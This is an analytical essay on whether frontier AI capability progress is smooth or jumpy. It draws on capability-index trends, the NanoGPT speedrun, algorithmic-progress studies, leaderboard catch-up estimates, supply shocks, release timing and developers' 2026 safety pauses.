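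1. Fit each curve to the early data.
2. Use it to predict later results, and record the average error up to six months ahead.
3. Add the next result to the data and repeat.

On the first three measures, fitting separate trend lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, and progress was two to three times as fast afterward. The broad conclusion held when Epoch AI used only the companies' main numbered releases, and when it filled in daily values between releases so that more frequent releases would not be mistaken for faster progress.

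On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the data best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

Other accelerating curves fit each individual measure almost as well as the two lines did, so the data cannot establish an exact growth rate. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that ECI growth rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year in April 2024, five months before o1-mini. It also found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizon from October 2024. Its ECI estimates go back to December 2021, and those from before 2023 are very uncertain.

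The choice between fitting one line and two matters more for judging smoothness than the exact rates do. With two lines, growth was steady before and after one large, rare break. Someone forecasting in early 2024 could have fitted the first line but could not have predicted the break, so the small scatter since then understates the error to expect in a forecast over several years.

### What the index averages away

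Overall progress can also be steady when its parts are very uneven. A model such as GPT-5 first learns to predict text, which is called *pretraining*, and is then trained further to follow instructions and reason. In November 2026 OpenAI published its internal measurements of how well its models predict text after pretraining alone. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, differed little on this measure. A huge improvement followed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

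The ECI rose by about 27 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from something other than better pretraining. thezvi credits the later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the pretraining curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. If the measurements are right, one source of progress took over from another, and overall progress stayed close to linear even though the contributions from each source did not.

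Progress is also uneven across tasks. Lee calculated separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Its release raised the overall frontier by about 2 points but did not raise the frontier in software engineering. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration since 2024 may not apply to every field. The three measures that showed it consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results.

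Some benchmarks have moved much more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a model can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments function. The foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that no frontier model scored above 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. In early September, it reported a score of 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

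The percentage scale exaggerates this leap, as it did with the mathematics test at the beginning, but it does not seem to explain all of it. Going from 0.5% to 62.7% multiplies the odds of success by more than 300. Under the ECI formula, that would take roughly 28 ECI points on a benchmark with the slope of the original ARC-AGI, but the frontier rose by only about 10 in those six months. ARC-AGI-3 may have a much steeper slope, or models may have improved unusually fast at this kind of task.

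The score also depends partly on the software around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on the same test. The ARC Prize Foundation also obtained that figure, using software that relied on OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. It obtained the 62.7%, which is 37 percentage points lower, on the same day with standard software that treats all developers alike.

The effects of a new model can jump even when the frontier hardly moves. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software security flaws by itself, and that partner organisations were already using it to find and fix them. In the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 major organisations disclosed each month. They disclosed around 1,500 in the two highest severity categories in June, more than 3.5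 times the monthly record before Mythos was released.

Nothing similar happened to the ECI frontier, which gained 3.2 points in April and 0.8 in June, though Mythos Preview is not among the scored models. Besides capability, the count depends on how many organisations had access to the model, how hard they looked, and when they published, so flaws found over several months could have appeared together in June. But a model that is only somewhat better in general may be the first that is good enough for a particular job, and people may then use it for that job on a large scale within weeks.

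## Are the advances behind the frontier many and small, or few and large?

With fewer than two effective developers, averaging across companies explains little of the frontier's steady progress. The averaging could instead happen inside a company, across hundreds of separate improvements. This would smooth progress only if the improvements are numerous and similar in size, and the evidence on that is mixed.

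### Compute and ideas

A developer can improve its models by using more *compute*, the number of calculations used in training, or by having better ideas. It can increase compute almost continuously, by adding a few more chips or training for another day, but ideas, such as a new network design or a better way of choosing data, come one at a time.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper, gives the usual way of separating the two:

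$$C = A \cdot T$$

Here $C$ is an index of capability, $T$ is training compute and $A$ is the quality of the algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, the growth of $C$ is the growth of $A$ plus the growth of $T$, so researchers usually estimate the growth of $A$ as the part of capability growth that compute does not explain.

Steady growth in compute makes overall progress smoother than progress in algorithms alone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier estimates that the compute behind language models grew about ten-million-fold in roughly a decade, while algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms then provided 38% of the combined growth. If the algorithmic part had a scatter of 50% and compute grew perfectly steadily, total growth would have a scatter of only 19%.

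Compute growth is one reason smooth progress inside a company looks jumpy from outside. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, or about 12% a month. A developer that follows this trend and trains a new model every nine months uses 2.9 times as much compute each time. It also adopts whatever its researchers have found since they designed the last model.

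Conversely, a sudden discovery looks gradual if a developer releases it in several versions, as OpenAI did with o1-mini, o1 and o3. We can't tell these cases apart from release dates and scores alone, so it helps to look at individual ideas.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The most detailed public record of such ideas comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. The model has 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), about as many as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Everyone can see the code and build on the fastest entry so far.

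METR (2026) counted 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026. The first was the starting point, at 45 minutes, and the next 81 made training 33 times as fast. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists the time of each early record, and the steps between them were unequal. The last column gives each group's share of the total speed-up on a logarithmic scale.

| Records | Cut in training time per step | Steps | Share of total speed-up |
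|---|---|---|---|
| 2–19 | 20% to 32% | 5 | 46% |
| 2–19 | 10% to 20% | 4 | 14% |
| 2–19 | 5% to 10% | 6 | 13% |
| 2–19 | Under 5% | 3 | 4% |
| 20–82 | At most 8% | 63 | 24% |

Five of the 81 steps made nearly half of the progress. By the inverse Herfindahl index, the 81 steps average out about as well as 18 equal ones. Progress looks much smoother after record 19, when training time fell by another 57% in 63 steps averaging a little over 1% each.

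The large early steps mostly used or adapted existing methods. In April, METR (2026) used an AI model to help classify the first 77 records by the source of their ideas. Methods imported from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing methods contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the speedrun contributed a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invention. This was Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. It cut training time by 21%, and developers later used it in much larger models, including Kimi K2.

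The biggest step, at 32%, included four changes, some of them known techniques such as a different activation function. In that sense a record resembles a model release, which also combines several ideas into one visible jump.

METR had an AI model estimate the hours of work behind each record and found no correlation between the hours and the size of the speed-up. Two prolific contributors said most of their time went into ideas that failed. They had become more skilled, but good ideas had become harder to find, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. METR estimates that each 1% improvement since early 2025 has taken about 16 hours of work, but considers this figure very uncertain.

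Progress came in small steps but was uneven over time. The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Changes in how many people were trying could explain both the stall and the later drop. METR's estimate of hours wouldn't show such changes, because it covers only contributions that set a record, and unsuccessful attempts weren't recorded.

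Some of these improvements may also help little in other setups. Jordan says some of the methods are unlikely to work on much larger models. But when he used the October 2024 version, which was already more than three times as fast as the starting point, to train a model 12 times as large, the model reached GPT-2's level at 2.5 times lower cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that optimisations for a particular setup always hit a ceiling, though new hardware and larger models keep creating more of this work. A long series of small gains on one setup therefore need not add up to a lasting trend.

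### Two ideas that outweigh the rest

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by testing the changes behind it. They trained small models, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components saved less than half of the compute. Together, the tested changes gave a 7.9-fold gain over an older type of network. Multiplying their separate results would give a 21.7-fold gain, which overstates the total because improvements often overlap.

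They then tested whether some ideas become more valuable as models grow. Before 2017, a common design for language models was the *LSTM*, a network that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The *Transformer*, which Google researchers introduced that year, processes many words in parallel. In the experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending these curves to the compute levels of 2023 gives the following breakdown:

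| Source of improvement | Gain in efficiency | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other improvements included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The second row refers to the 2022 correction of an earlier rule, which had led developers to put too much of their extra compute into larger models and too little into more training data. The resulting inefficiency grew with scale.

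These shares correspond to about 1.8 equal-sized ideas. If the ideas arrived as independent random jumps, progress from ideas would have a scatter of about 75% over the whole period, and total progress, which includes steady compute growth, would have a scatter of about 25%. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has come more in bursts than the usual smooth trends suggest.

The breakdown depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and frontier models in 2023 were thousands of times larger. LSTMs might do better with more careful tuning at each size. The two large ideas still accounted for more than half of the total when Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the estimated difference in scaling by 25%. Their reconstruction falls short of the earlier 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5. Even if many small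 ideas explained that whole gap, the two large ones would still account for 72% of the total.

An earlier study found a smaller role for the Transformer. According to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, the study valued it at almost two years of algorithmic progress and found that the overall rate neither sped up nor slowed down. But Gundlach and colleagues let the Transformer's advantage grow with compute, while earlier work usually described each innovation by a single multiplier.

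The speedrun and this reconstruction are compatible because they cover different kinds of ideas. The speedrun fixes the model's size and source of data, and a method that only helps huge models would not shorten a two-minute run. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which shares an author with the reconstruction, examined the speedrun and found no clear case of a method whose benefit depends strongly on scale. Efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year at the speedrun's small scale, compared with 2.1-fold for frontier-scale models in the reconstruction.

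### A large idea can pay off gradually

Even if progress comes from a few ideas, the gains can arrive gradually. The Transformer was a large advance from the start, with about a 77-fold advantage over the LSTM at 2017 compute levels, but this advantage kept growing as developers trained larger models. Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of modern Transformers with LSTMs and find that the measured gain rises by about 63% a year. The design stays the same, and all of the growth comes from increased compute. When compared with an ordinary Transformer instead of an LSTM, the same models have a constant twofold advantage.

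Economists who estimate algorithmic progress as the capability growth that compute doesn't explain could therefore mistake one old discovery for a steady stream of new ones. The smoothness of the frontier depends less on how gains are attributed than on when they arrive, and after the Transformer was invented, its further benefits arrived as evenly as new chips did.

Compute can also limit how much a new idea helps at first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough compute to use them. Without it, even a very large algorithmic advance adds nothing at first, and its gains reach the frontier over months or years as compute grows.

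This makes progress smoother but also more dependent on a single input, compute. If compute stopped growing, gains that seemed to come from a steady flow of research would stop too. Large ideas may also be harder to discover without compute because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, a method that depends on scale can look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are the clearest recent case of a single innovation that moved the frontier. OpenAI trained o1 with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good results. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much this was worth by asking how much more training compute GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, would have needed to match it:

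1. Relate training compute to test scores for a series of OpenAI models.
2. Use that curve to find the compute that corresponds to o1's score.
3. Divide it by the compute used to train GPT-4o.

On a test of graduate-level science questions, the estimate was about nine times as much. Estimates for other tests and for Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models themselves probably needed less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

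At the 4.1-fold annual growth in compute, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. The break between the two trend lines on the ECI equaled only about nine months of earlier progress. One reason for the difference is that the index covers more kinds of tasks, and reasoning helped little with some of them, such as guessing where a photograph was taken. Another is that earlier progress on the ECI came from ideas as well as compute.

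The estimate is rough because it relies on a few models and on guesses about which model each one was built from. For Anthropic, about half of the gain came from training and half from letting the model think longer when answering. Longer thinking uses extra computing that someone pays for each time, so that half of the gain is not a free improvement in efficiency.

Besides producing a one-off gain, reasoning models let developers use compute in two new ways, by doing more reinforcement learning and by having models reason for longer. In 2025 Epoch AI expected high returns from this approach for at least another year, and the frontier has kept rising at the faster rate since.

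### Hanson, Christiano and Yudkowsky

The debate over the size of AI advances predates reasoning models. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated whether one project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. When Hanson returned to the question in 2018, he expected AI to bring rapid change spread across many teams, because research on innovation shows that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances. He thought one team could jump far ahead only if AI progress were unusually concentrated in a few large advances.

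Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind system that learned Go without human examples and quickly surpassed earlier programs. Hanson replied that one large advance shouldn't much change our view of the overall distribution of advances, just as one big earthquake is little evidence of how often earthquakes happen. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

Hanson also proposed a citation test. If machine learning were lumpier than other fields, a few of its papers should receive an unusually large share of citations. Relative to their field's average, citations follow nearly the same curve in most disciplines, and he expected machine learning to be no exception. He admitted that citations might reflect only how an advance ranks within its field, not how large it is. The common curve is also log-normal and very unequal, so matching it would show that machine learning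 resembles other fields, not that its advances are small. Scherer and Harhoff's data, in which the top tenth of innovations earned about half or more of the returns, also fit poorly with Hanson's claim that small innovations hold most of the value.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a different argument for smooth progress in a 2018 essay on the speed of AI development. Before it is possible to build a technology that works extremely well, it is usually possible to build a slightly worse version. If many capable people are competing, somebody will probably build the worse version first, so the better version will be only a small improvement. Large jumps should therefore happen mostly where few people are trying to build the technology.

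Competition could smooth progress in several ways:

- Many people work on separate parts of a system, so their successes average out.
- More searchers find the easy, large improvements early and leave smaller ones for later.
- The skills and knowledge of a whole field may grow steadily, even if single discoveries do not.
- Researchers may stop improving a system once it beats the record. Batch normalisation, a 2015 method that made neural networks much easier to train, cut the best error rate on the ImageNet image test only from 4.94% to 4.82%.

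The speedrun fits the second explanation well, since its large steps came early and none of the last 63 steps exceeded 8%. The fourth explanation is less reassuring for forecasters, because if researchers stop once they beat the record only because that is all they need, a developer with a stronger reason to continue could go much further with the same idea.

In a debate with Christiano in late 2021, Yudkowsky replied that a crowded field can still overlook an important idea. One group may then find it, and smooth curves drawn beforehand would not have predicted the discovery. He also doubted that steady progress on a measurable quantity implies steady changes in what AI can do in the world.

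A commenter on Hanson's post illustrated that last point with the first nuclear bomb. Many small improvements went into it, none of which produced a nuclear explosion alone. Combined, they raised the largest possible nuclear yield from zero to 22 kilotons. Small ideas can therefore produce a large jump when each is useless without the others. The benefits of a large idea can also arrive gradually if they depend on scale.

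After the 2021 debate, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, within days of each other, so the advance was not confined to one developer. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast, but only by a factor of about two, and both men had thought it unlikely.

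Reasoning models are a more direct test. Yudkowsky was right that an important idea could come from one company and break a trend that outsiders had fitted. But other developers caught up within a few months, which is much closer to what Hanson and Christiano expected. A more complex idea, or one that its discoverer kept secret, might take longer to copy.

### How often have other technologies jumped?

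Older technologies offer more examples than AI does. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts looks for cases in which one advance pushed a measure of progress far above its previous trend. It measures the size of such a *discontinuity* by how many years the old trend would have taken to produce the same improvement. If a measure had been rising by two points a year and one invention added 30, the discontinuity would be 15 years. In computer chess, a jump in 2007 equaled a little over five years of progress at the previous rate.

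Jumps equal to more than ten years of earlier progress were rare. AI Impacts had verified about five when it wrote the page and knew of several other likely cases. By 2020, it had finished its search, which covered 37 trends. It found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that each equaled more than a century of earlier progress on some measure, and 53 smaller or less certain ones.

How AI Impacts chose its cases limits what we can infer from these counts. Korzekwa (2022) explains in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that most candidates came from crowdsourced suggestions of possible discontinuities, and that the group favoured those with clear measures of progress. A list of suspected jumps should contain more jumps than a random sample of technologies. AI Impacts also excluded cases in which a measure first rose from zero, because any new product would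 count as an infinite jump. That could leave out important cases if AI gains an ability that no machine had before.

The older evidence on algorithms suggests smooth progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Grace found that improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth over several years. She warned that people are more likely to notice and measure problems on which progress is fast, so her estimates of how fast progress was were probably too high.

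Measuring jumps in years of past progress also makes them look smaller in fast-moving fields. Korzekwa reports that the brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, but every six months in the years after the laser was invented in 1960. A tenfold improvement would have counted as a jump of 33 years at the first pace and less than two years at the second. Several famous inventions likewise looked like smaller jumps when Korzekwa and colleagues examined the progress just before them.

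Reasoning models fall far short of the ten-year threshold by this standard, whether they were worth nine months of progress or 20. The shortfall is as much because AI was already improving quickly as because the innovation was modest.

A search for jumps can also miss changes of pace. Korzekwa found that major inventions often lead to faster progress afterwards. Telecommunications performance doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years after. Computer hardware, however, kept to a remarkably smooth trend through several changes in the underlying technology. Reasoning models fit the more common pattern, since growth was faster after they appeared. Each year, that faster growth adds about 8 ECI points to the error of a forecast made in early 2024, which is more than the initial jump added.

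## Do the developers' jumps offset each other or come together?

Several developers make the total smoother than one only if their good and bad years do not fully coincide. Suppose two equal developers each have a volatility of 30% in yearly progress. The volatility of their average is 21% if their progress is independent and 26% if it has a correlation of 0.5. It falls to 15% if the correlation is −0.5, meaning each tends to speed up when the other slows down.

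Developers' jumps can offset each other best when there are only a few developers, because three or more developers can't all move in opposite directions to one another. The average correlation between $N$ developers can't be lower than $-1/(N-1)$, which is −0.5 for three developers and −0.11 for ten. It can be as high as 1 for any number of developers, and if it stays positive, adding developers can't reduce volatility below a certain level.

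### Do laggards catch up?

The most detailed evidence on how developers follow one another comes from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The votes produce ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) used ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 in eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. They studied 12 developers that each replaced their top-rated model at least four times, for a total of 106 replacements and 848 observations.

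For each replacement and category, they compared two numbers: the old model's gap to the best rival, $g$, and the improvement from the old model to the new one, $\Delta\theta$. They then estimated

$$\Delta\theta_{ikt} = \eta_{ik} + \gamma_{kt} + \beta g_{ikt} + \varepsilon_{ikt}$$

The term $\eta_{ik}$ removes what is typical of developer $i$ in category $k$, and $\gamma_{kt}$ removes what is typical of that category in quarter $t$. The slope $\beta$, which measures catch-up, was estimated at 0.48 with a standard error of 0.12, so a gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. If nothing else changed, a 100-point gap would shrink to 52 points after one new model and 27 after two. The slope was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

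Raman and colleagues repeated the estimate in several ways:

| Version | Estimated slope |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.48 |
| Gap to the second-best rival | 0.49 |
| Gap to the average of the top three | 0.52 |
| Releases in 2025 only | 0.46 |
| Releases in 2026 only | 0.85 |
| Two halves of the sample, taking alternate releases | 0.50 and 0.33 |
| Also removing each release's average improvement | 0.95 |

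The slope also stayed positive when they controlled for a model's overall strength, although it was largest for weaker models.

### How much of this is regression to the mean?

A model with an unusually low score will usually have a better successor even if its developer pays no attention to rivals. One reason is noise in the ratings. If the old model got too few votes by chance, its gap to rivals looks too large, and so does the improvement that follows.

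Noise in the ratings explains only a small part of the result. When Raman and colleagues used the ratings' published error margins to remove the effect of noise, the slope fell from 0.487 to 0.480. They also split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and rated the same models twice. A gap in one half predicted "improvement" in the other with a slope of 0.10, about a fifth of the main estimate, although no model had changed. These votes covered only April to July 2025 and three of the eight categories, so the figure is a rough guide.

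Subtracting each developer's own average causes a bigger problem, which neither check addresses. Suppose each developer's rating followed a random walk around the common trend, with no catch-up. In a short series, a developer that is below its own average at one point must be above it at another, so its low scores tend to come before rises. With $T$ releases per developer, the resulting spurious slope is about $3/(T+1)$, a standard result.

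With about nine releases per developer, the main sample gives a spurious slope of roughly 0.3, and the estimate of 0.48 is only about one and a half standard errors above that. The same formula gives a spurious slope of about 0.5 for the 2025 releases and 0.7 for the 2026 releases, because those samples are shorter. The rise in the estimated slope from 0.46 to 0.85 is therefore poor evidence that catch-up has sped up.

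The 0.95 in the last row is too large for this explanation. It compares categories within the same release and suggests that a developer's unusual weakness in, say, coding mostly disappears with its next model. This evens out the developer's own strengths and weaknesses, but it does not show that the developer as a whole is catching up with the leader.

If rivals pull laggards forward, a stronger rival should predict a better next model. Raman and colleagues tested this by predicting each new model's rating, with the old model's rating and the best rival's rating as separate predictors. The old model's rating had a coefficient of 0.36. The rival's had a coefficient of −0.08, with a standard error of 0.12, so they found no sign of this effect. They conclude that developers improve most where they are weak, whether or not rivals are unusually strong there.

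This test subtracts whatever is typical of all developers in a quarter, so if everyone adopts the same new method at once, the whole gain drops out of the calculation. The test can therefore provide evidence against selective copying of a rival's strengths, but little evidence about the spillovers that matter most for the frontier.

Model ratings also moved closer together, a simpler finding that does not depend on the regression. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top-rated model's lead over the tenth-ranked one fell by 53%, and its lead over the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Some of this narrowing could come from voters, who may find it harder to tell two very good answers apart than two mediocre ones.

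### How far behind are the followers?

Lags measured on the ECI avoid that problem. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models since January 2026 by four months on average, or 8 ECI points. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed US ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That comparison uses data up to December 2025, so the current lag may be different. The open-weight and Chinese groups overlap, because the strongest open-weight models of early 2026, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, came from China.

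The four-month lag and the 8-point gap are hard to reconcile, because at the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. Lags depend on how and when they are measured, since the frontier moves in steps. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April with a score of 151.6, a level Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier, which put it 6.1 points behind the best closed model. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points.

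These lags suggest that if every leading closed developer stopped, open-weight developers at their present pace would reach the stalled frontier in about four to seven months and could then begin to advance it. They would take longer if their present pace depends on learning from the leaders, which it probably does to some extent.

### How advances spread

An advance can reach other developers in at least four ways, which differ in speed and in what they carry:

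- **Publication** makes an idea available to everyone at once. Google's 2017 paper on the Transformer is the best-known case.
- **Staff moves** carry knowledge that nobody publishes, including which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.
- **Open weights** let other companies continue from a finished model. The coding company Cognition trained its SWE-2.1 model on top of an open-weight model from Moonshot, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs* reports.
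- **Rivals' outputs** can serve as training data, a practice called distillation. A developer collects answers from a rival's model and trains its own model to give similar ones. This is cheaper than rediscovering the rival's methods, but it works best for reaching the other model's level, not for passing it.

Open weights and distillation usually start only after the leader's release, so the followers' later jumps derive from the leader's and are not independent advances.

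Full and immediate sharing would also change how much research developers do. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. If every company publishes its findings immediately, none can get ahead, so research no longer improves a company's chance of winning the prize. Each company also bears the full risk that its research adds, so they all slow down to the pace they would have agreed on together. Spillovers could therefore keep developers level with each other but reduce how much research they do.

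Real publication is far from this ideal because, as Gan points out, it comes with a delay and companies keep some research private. In the model's illustrative numbers, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. A six-month publication delay would still multiply them by about 1.6, so much of the reward for being first would remain.

### Shocks that reach every developer

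A common shock moves several developers' progress in the same direction at once. AI companies share many suppliers. TSMC, for example, manufactures AI chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google, and these chips need specialized memory that only a few companies make. An earthquake at TSMC's factories or a memory shortage would slow every leading developer within months.

Suppliers and developers also have financial ties. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it sold about $26 billion of shares privately to seven companies, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026). The buyers included the chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, the memory maker Micron and a TSMC affiliate. OpenAI works with AMD on chip design. A crisis at one large supplier could therefore affect two rival developers' funding or plans as well as their chip supply.

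Power limits are more local. A delayed grid connection holds up one data centre, but a rival in another region may have no such problem. Power limits become a common shock only when their cause is widespread, such as a shortage of turbines or transformers.

Some shocks affect only one group of developers. FORSMILE notes that Nvidia's sales forecast includes no revenue from data-centre computing in China. US companies have held the frontier since 2023, so if Chinese developers have fewer chips, their lag may grow while the frontier advances as before.

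To see why common shocks matter so much, suppose each developer has a 20% chance of making no progress in a given year. If the developers are roughly level, the frontier stalls only when all of them stall. The last column assumes that half of that risk comes from a single event that stops everyone.

| Developers | Chance that all stall, independent risks | Chance that all stall, half the risk shared |
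|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

Three developers are enough to make a stall unlikely if their risks are independent, but going from three to ten hardly changes the chance of a stall if they share the same risk.

Slower growth in chip supply would more often slow progress than stop it. By the estimates quoted earlier, compute provided about 62% of the combined growth from compute and algorithms. If chip supply stopped growing for a year, every developer would lose roughly that share of its progress, however many developers there were.

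Developers could reduce the effect of a chip shortage by moving chips from customers to research. Progress may also slow by a smaller proportion than compute falls. In Gan's model, a company that halves the share of its compute going to research takes 22 months instead of 18 to make the same progress. But that calculation assumes that the total supply of compute keeps doubling every six months, which a chip shortage would prevent.

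Common shocks can also be positive. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and by the end of March 2025 DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had strong reasoning models of their own. This was one large event for the frontier, and more rivals would not have averaged it out, because they all improved together.

A binding law limiting the speed of AI development would slow all developers at once. Gan calculates that a rule limiting every company's research could make 18 months of progress take 69 months. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits but sets no such limit, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

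### When developers choose to release

The public frontier depends on when companies release models as well as when they build them. If every model came out six months after its developer finished it, the public frontier would follow the same path as the internal one, six months later. Release timing makes public progress smoother or rougher only if the delay varies between models.

Suppose the public frontier starts at 150 and the best internal model reaches 156 within six months. The table shows two ways internal progress could reach 156 and two ways of releasing the results.

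| Month | Internal, steady | Internal, sudden | Public, spread out | Public, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 152 | 156 | 152 | 150 |
| 4 | 154 | 156 | 154 | 150 |
| 6 | 156 | 156 | 156 | 156 |

Either internal history can produce the spread-out public series, since a company can release a sudden discovery in several versions, as OpenAI did with its reasoning models. Either can also produce the single jump, if companies wait for more safety tests or for a rival to release first. Release timing changes the path to month 6 but not the level reached by then, so it matters less over a year or more, unless companies keep lengthening the delay.

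A rival's release may prompt a company to release its own model. Google DeepMind took first place on the ECI in March 2025 and again that November, and both times OpenAI took it back within about three weeks. Nobody trains a frontier model from scratch that fast, so OpenAI must have had these models nearly ready. It may have brought the releases forward, or it may have planned those dates all along. Either way, having nearly finished models lets a rival respond quickly, which helps keep flat stretches short.

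Releases came unusually close together in late 2026. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 12 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, out of 44 for the year. The pace of the first nine months would have produced about five in that time. If releases followed a Poisson process at that pace, a period of that length would have 12 or more about one time in 200. This figure overstates how surprising the cluster is, because the newspaper chose the period afterwards and companies often release several versions together.

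Many of these models also had no chance of raising the frontier. For example, ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.2 alongside Muse Ember, which Meta calls its smallest and most efficient model. But the leading companies released their main models close together. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists release dates of 9 November for Fable 5.2, 17 November for GPT-6.2 Astra and 18 November for Gemini 4 Neon.

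According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report based on leaks, one user's bill in early November already listed GPT-6.2 Astra for about 20% of their requests in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The model's official release came two weeks later.

Fudenberg and Koh extend their model of two competing companies to include this delay. Each company's internal model becomes public after a fixed lag $L$, and until then its rival cannot see it. Suppose both companies have agreed to advance at a safe speed $g$, measured as a fraction of full speed. If one of them secretly switches to full speed, its rival notices nothing until the first faster model comes out. By then the secret lead is

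$$(1-g)L$$

With a safe speed of one half and a lag of six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. The lead remains after the rival speeds up too, so a longer lag makes it more tempting to break the agreement. In the model, no agreement to hold back survives when the danger of a disaster is low. When the danger is intermediate, an agreement can last only if the lag is short enough, and when the danger is high enough, it can last with any lag.

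The public frontier would keep rising at its old speed for the whole lag after the race begins. Smooth public growth is therefore weak evidence about what companies are doing internally at that moment. More openness could help. Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026) reports that when OpenAI published its measurements of how well its models predict text, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked other developers to adopt a common measure of this kind. A common measure would let rivals see part of each other's progress before release.

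### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work for safety reasons. This gives a rough test of whether rivals make up for a developer that slows down.

| Month | What stopped | Main new models |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. | None that raised the ECI record |
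| September | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models late in the month. | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both records, and Claude Opus 5.5 |
| October | OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release that month. | Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon |
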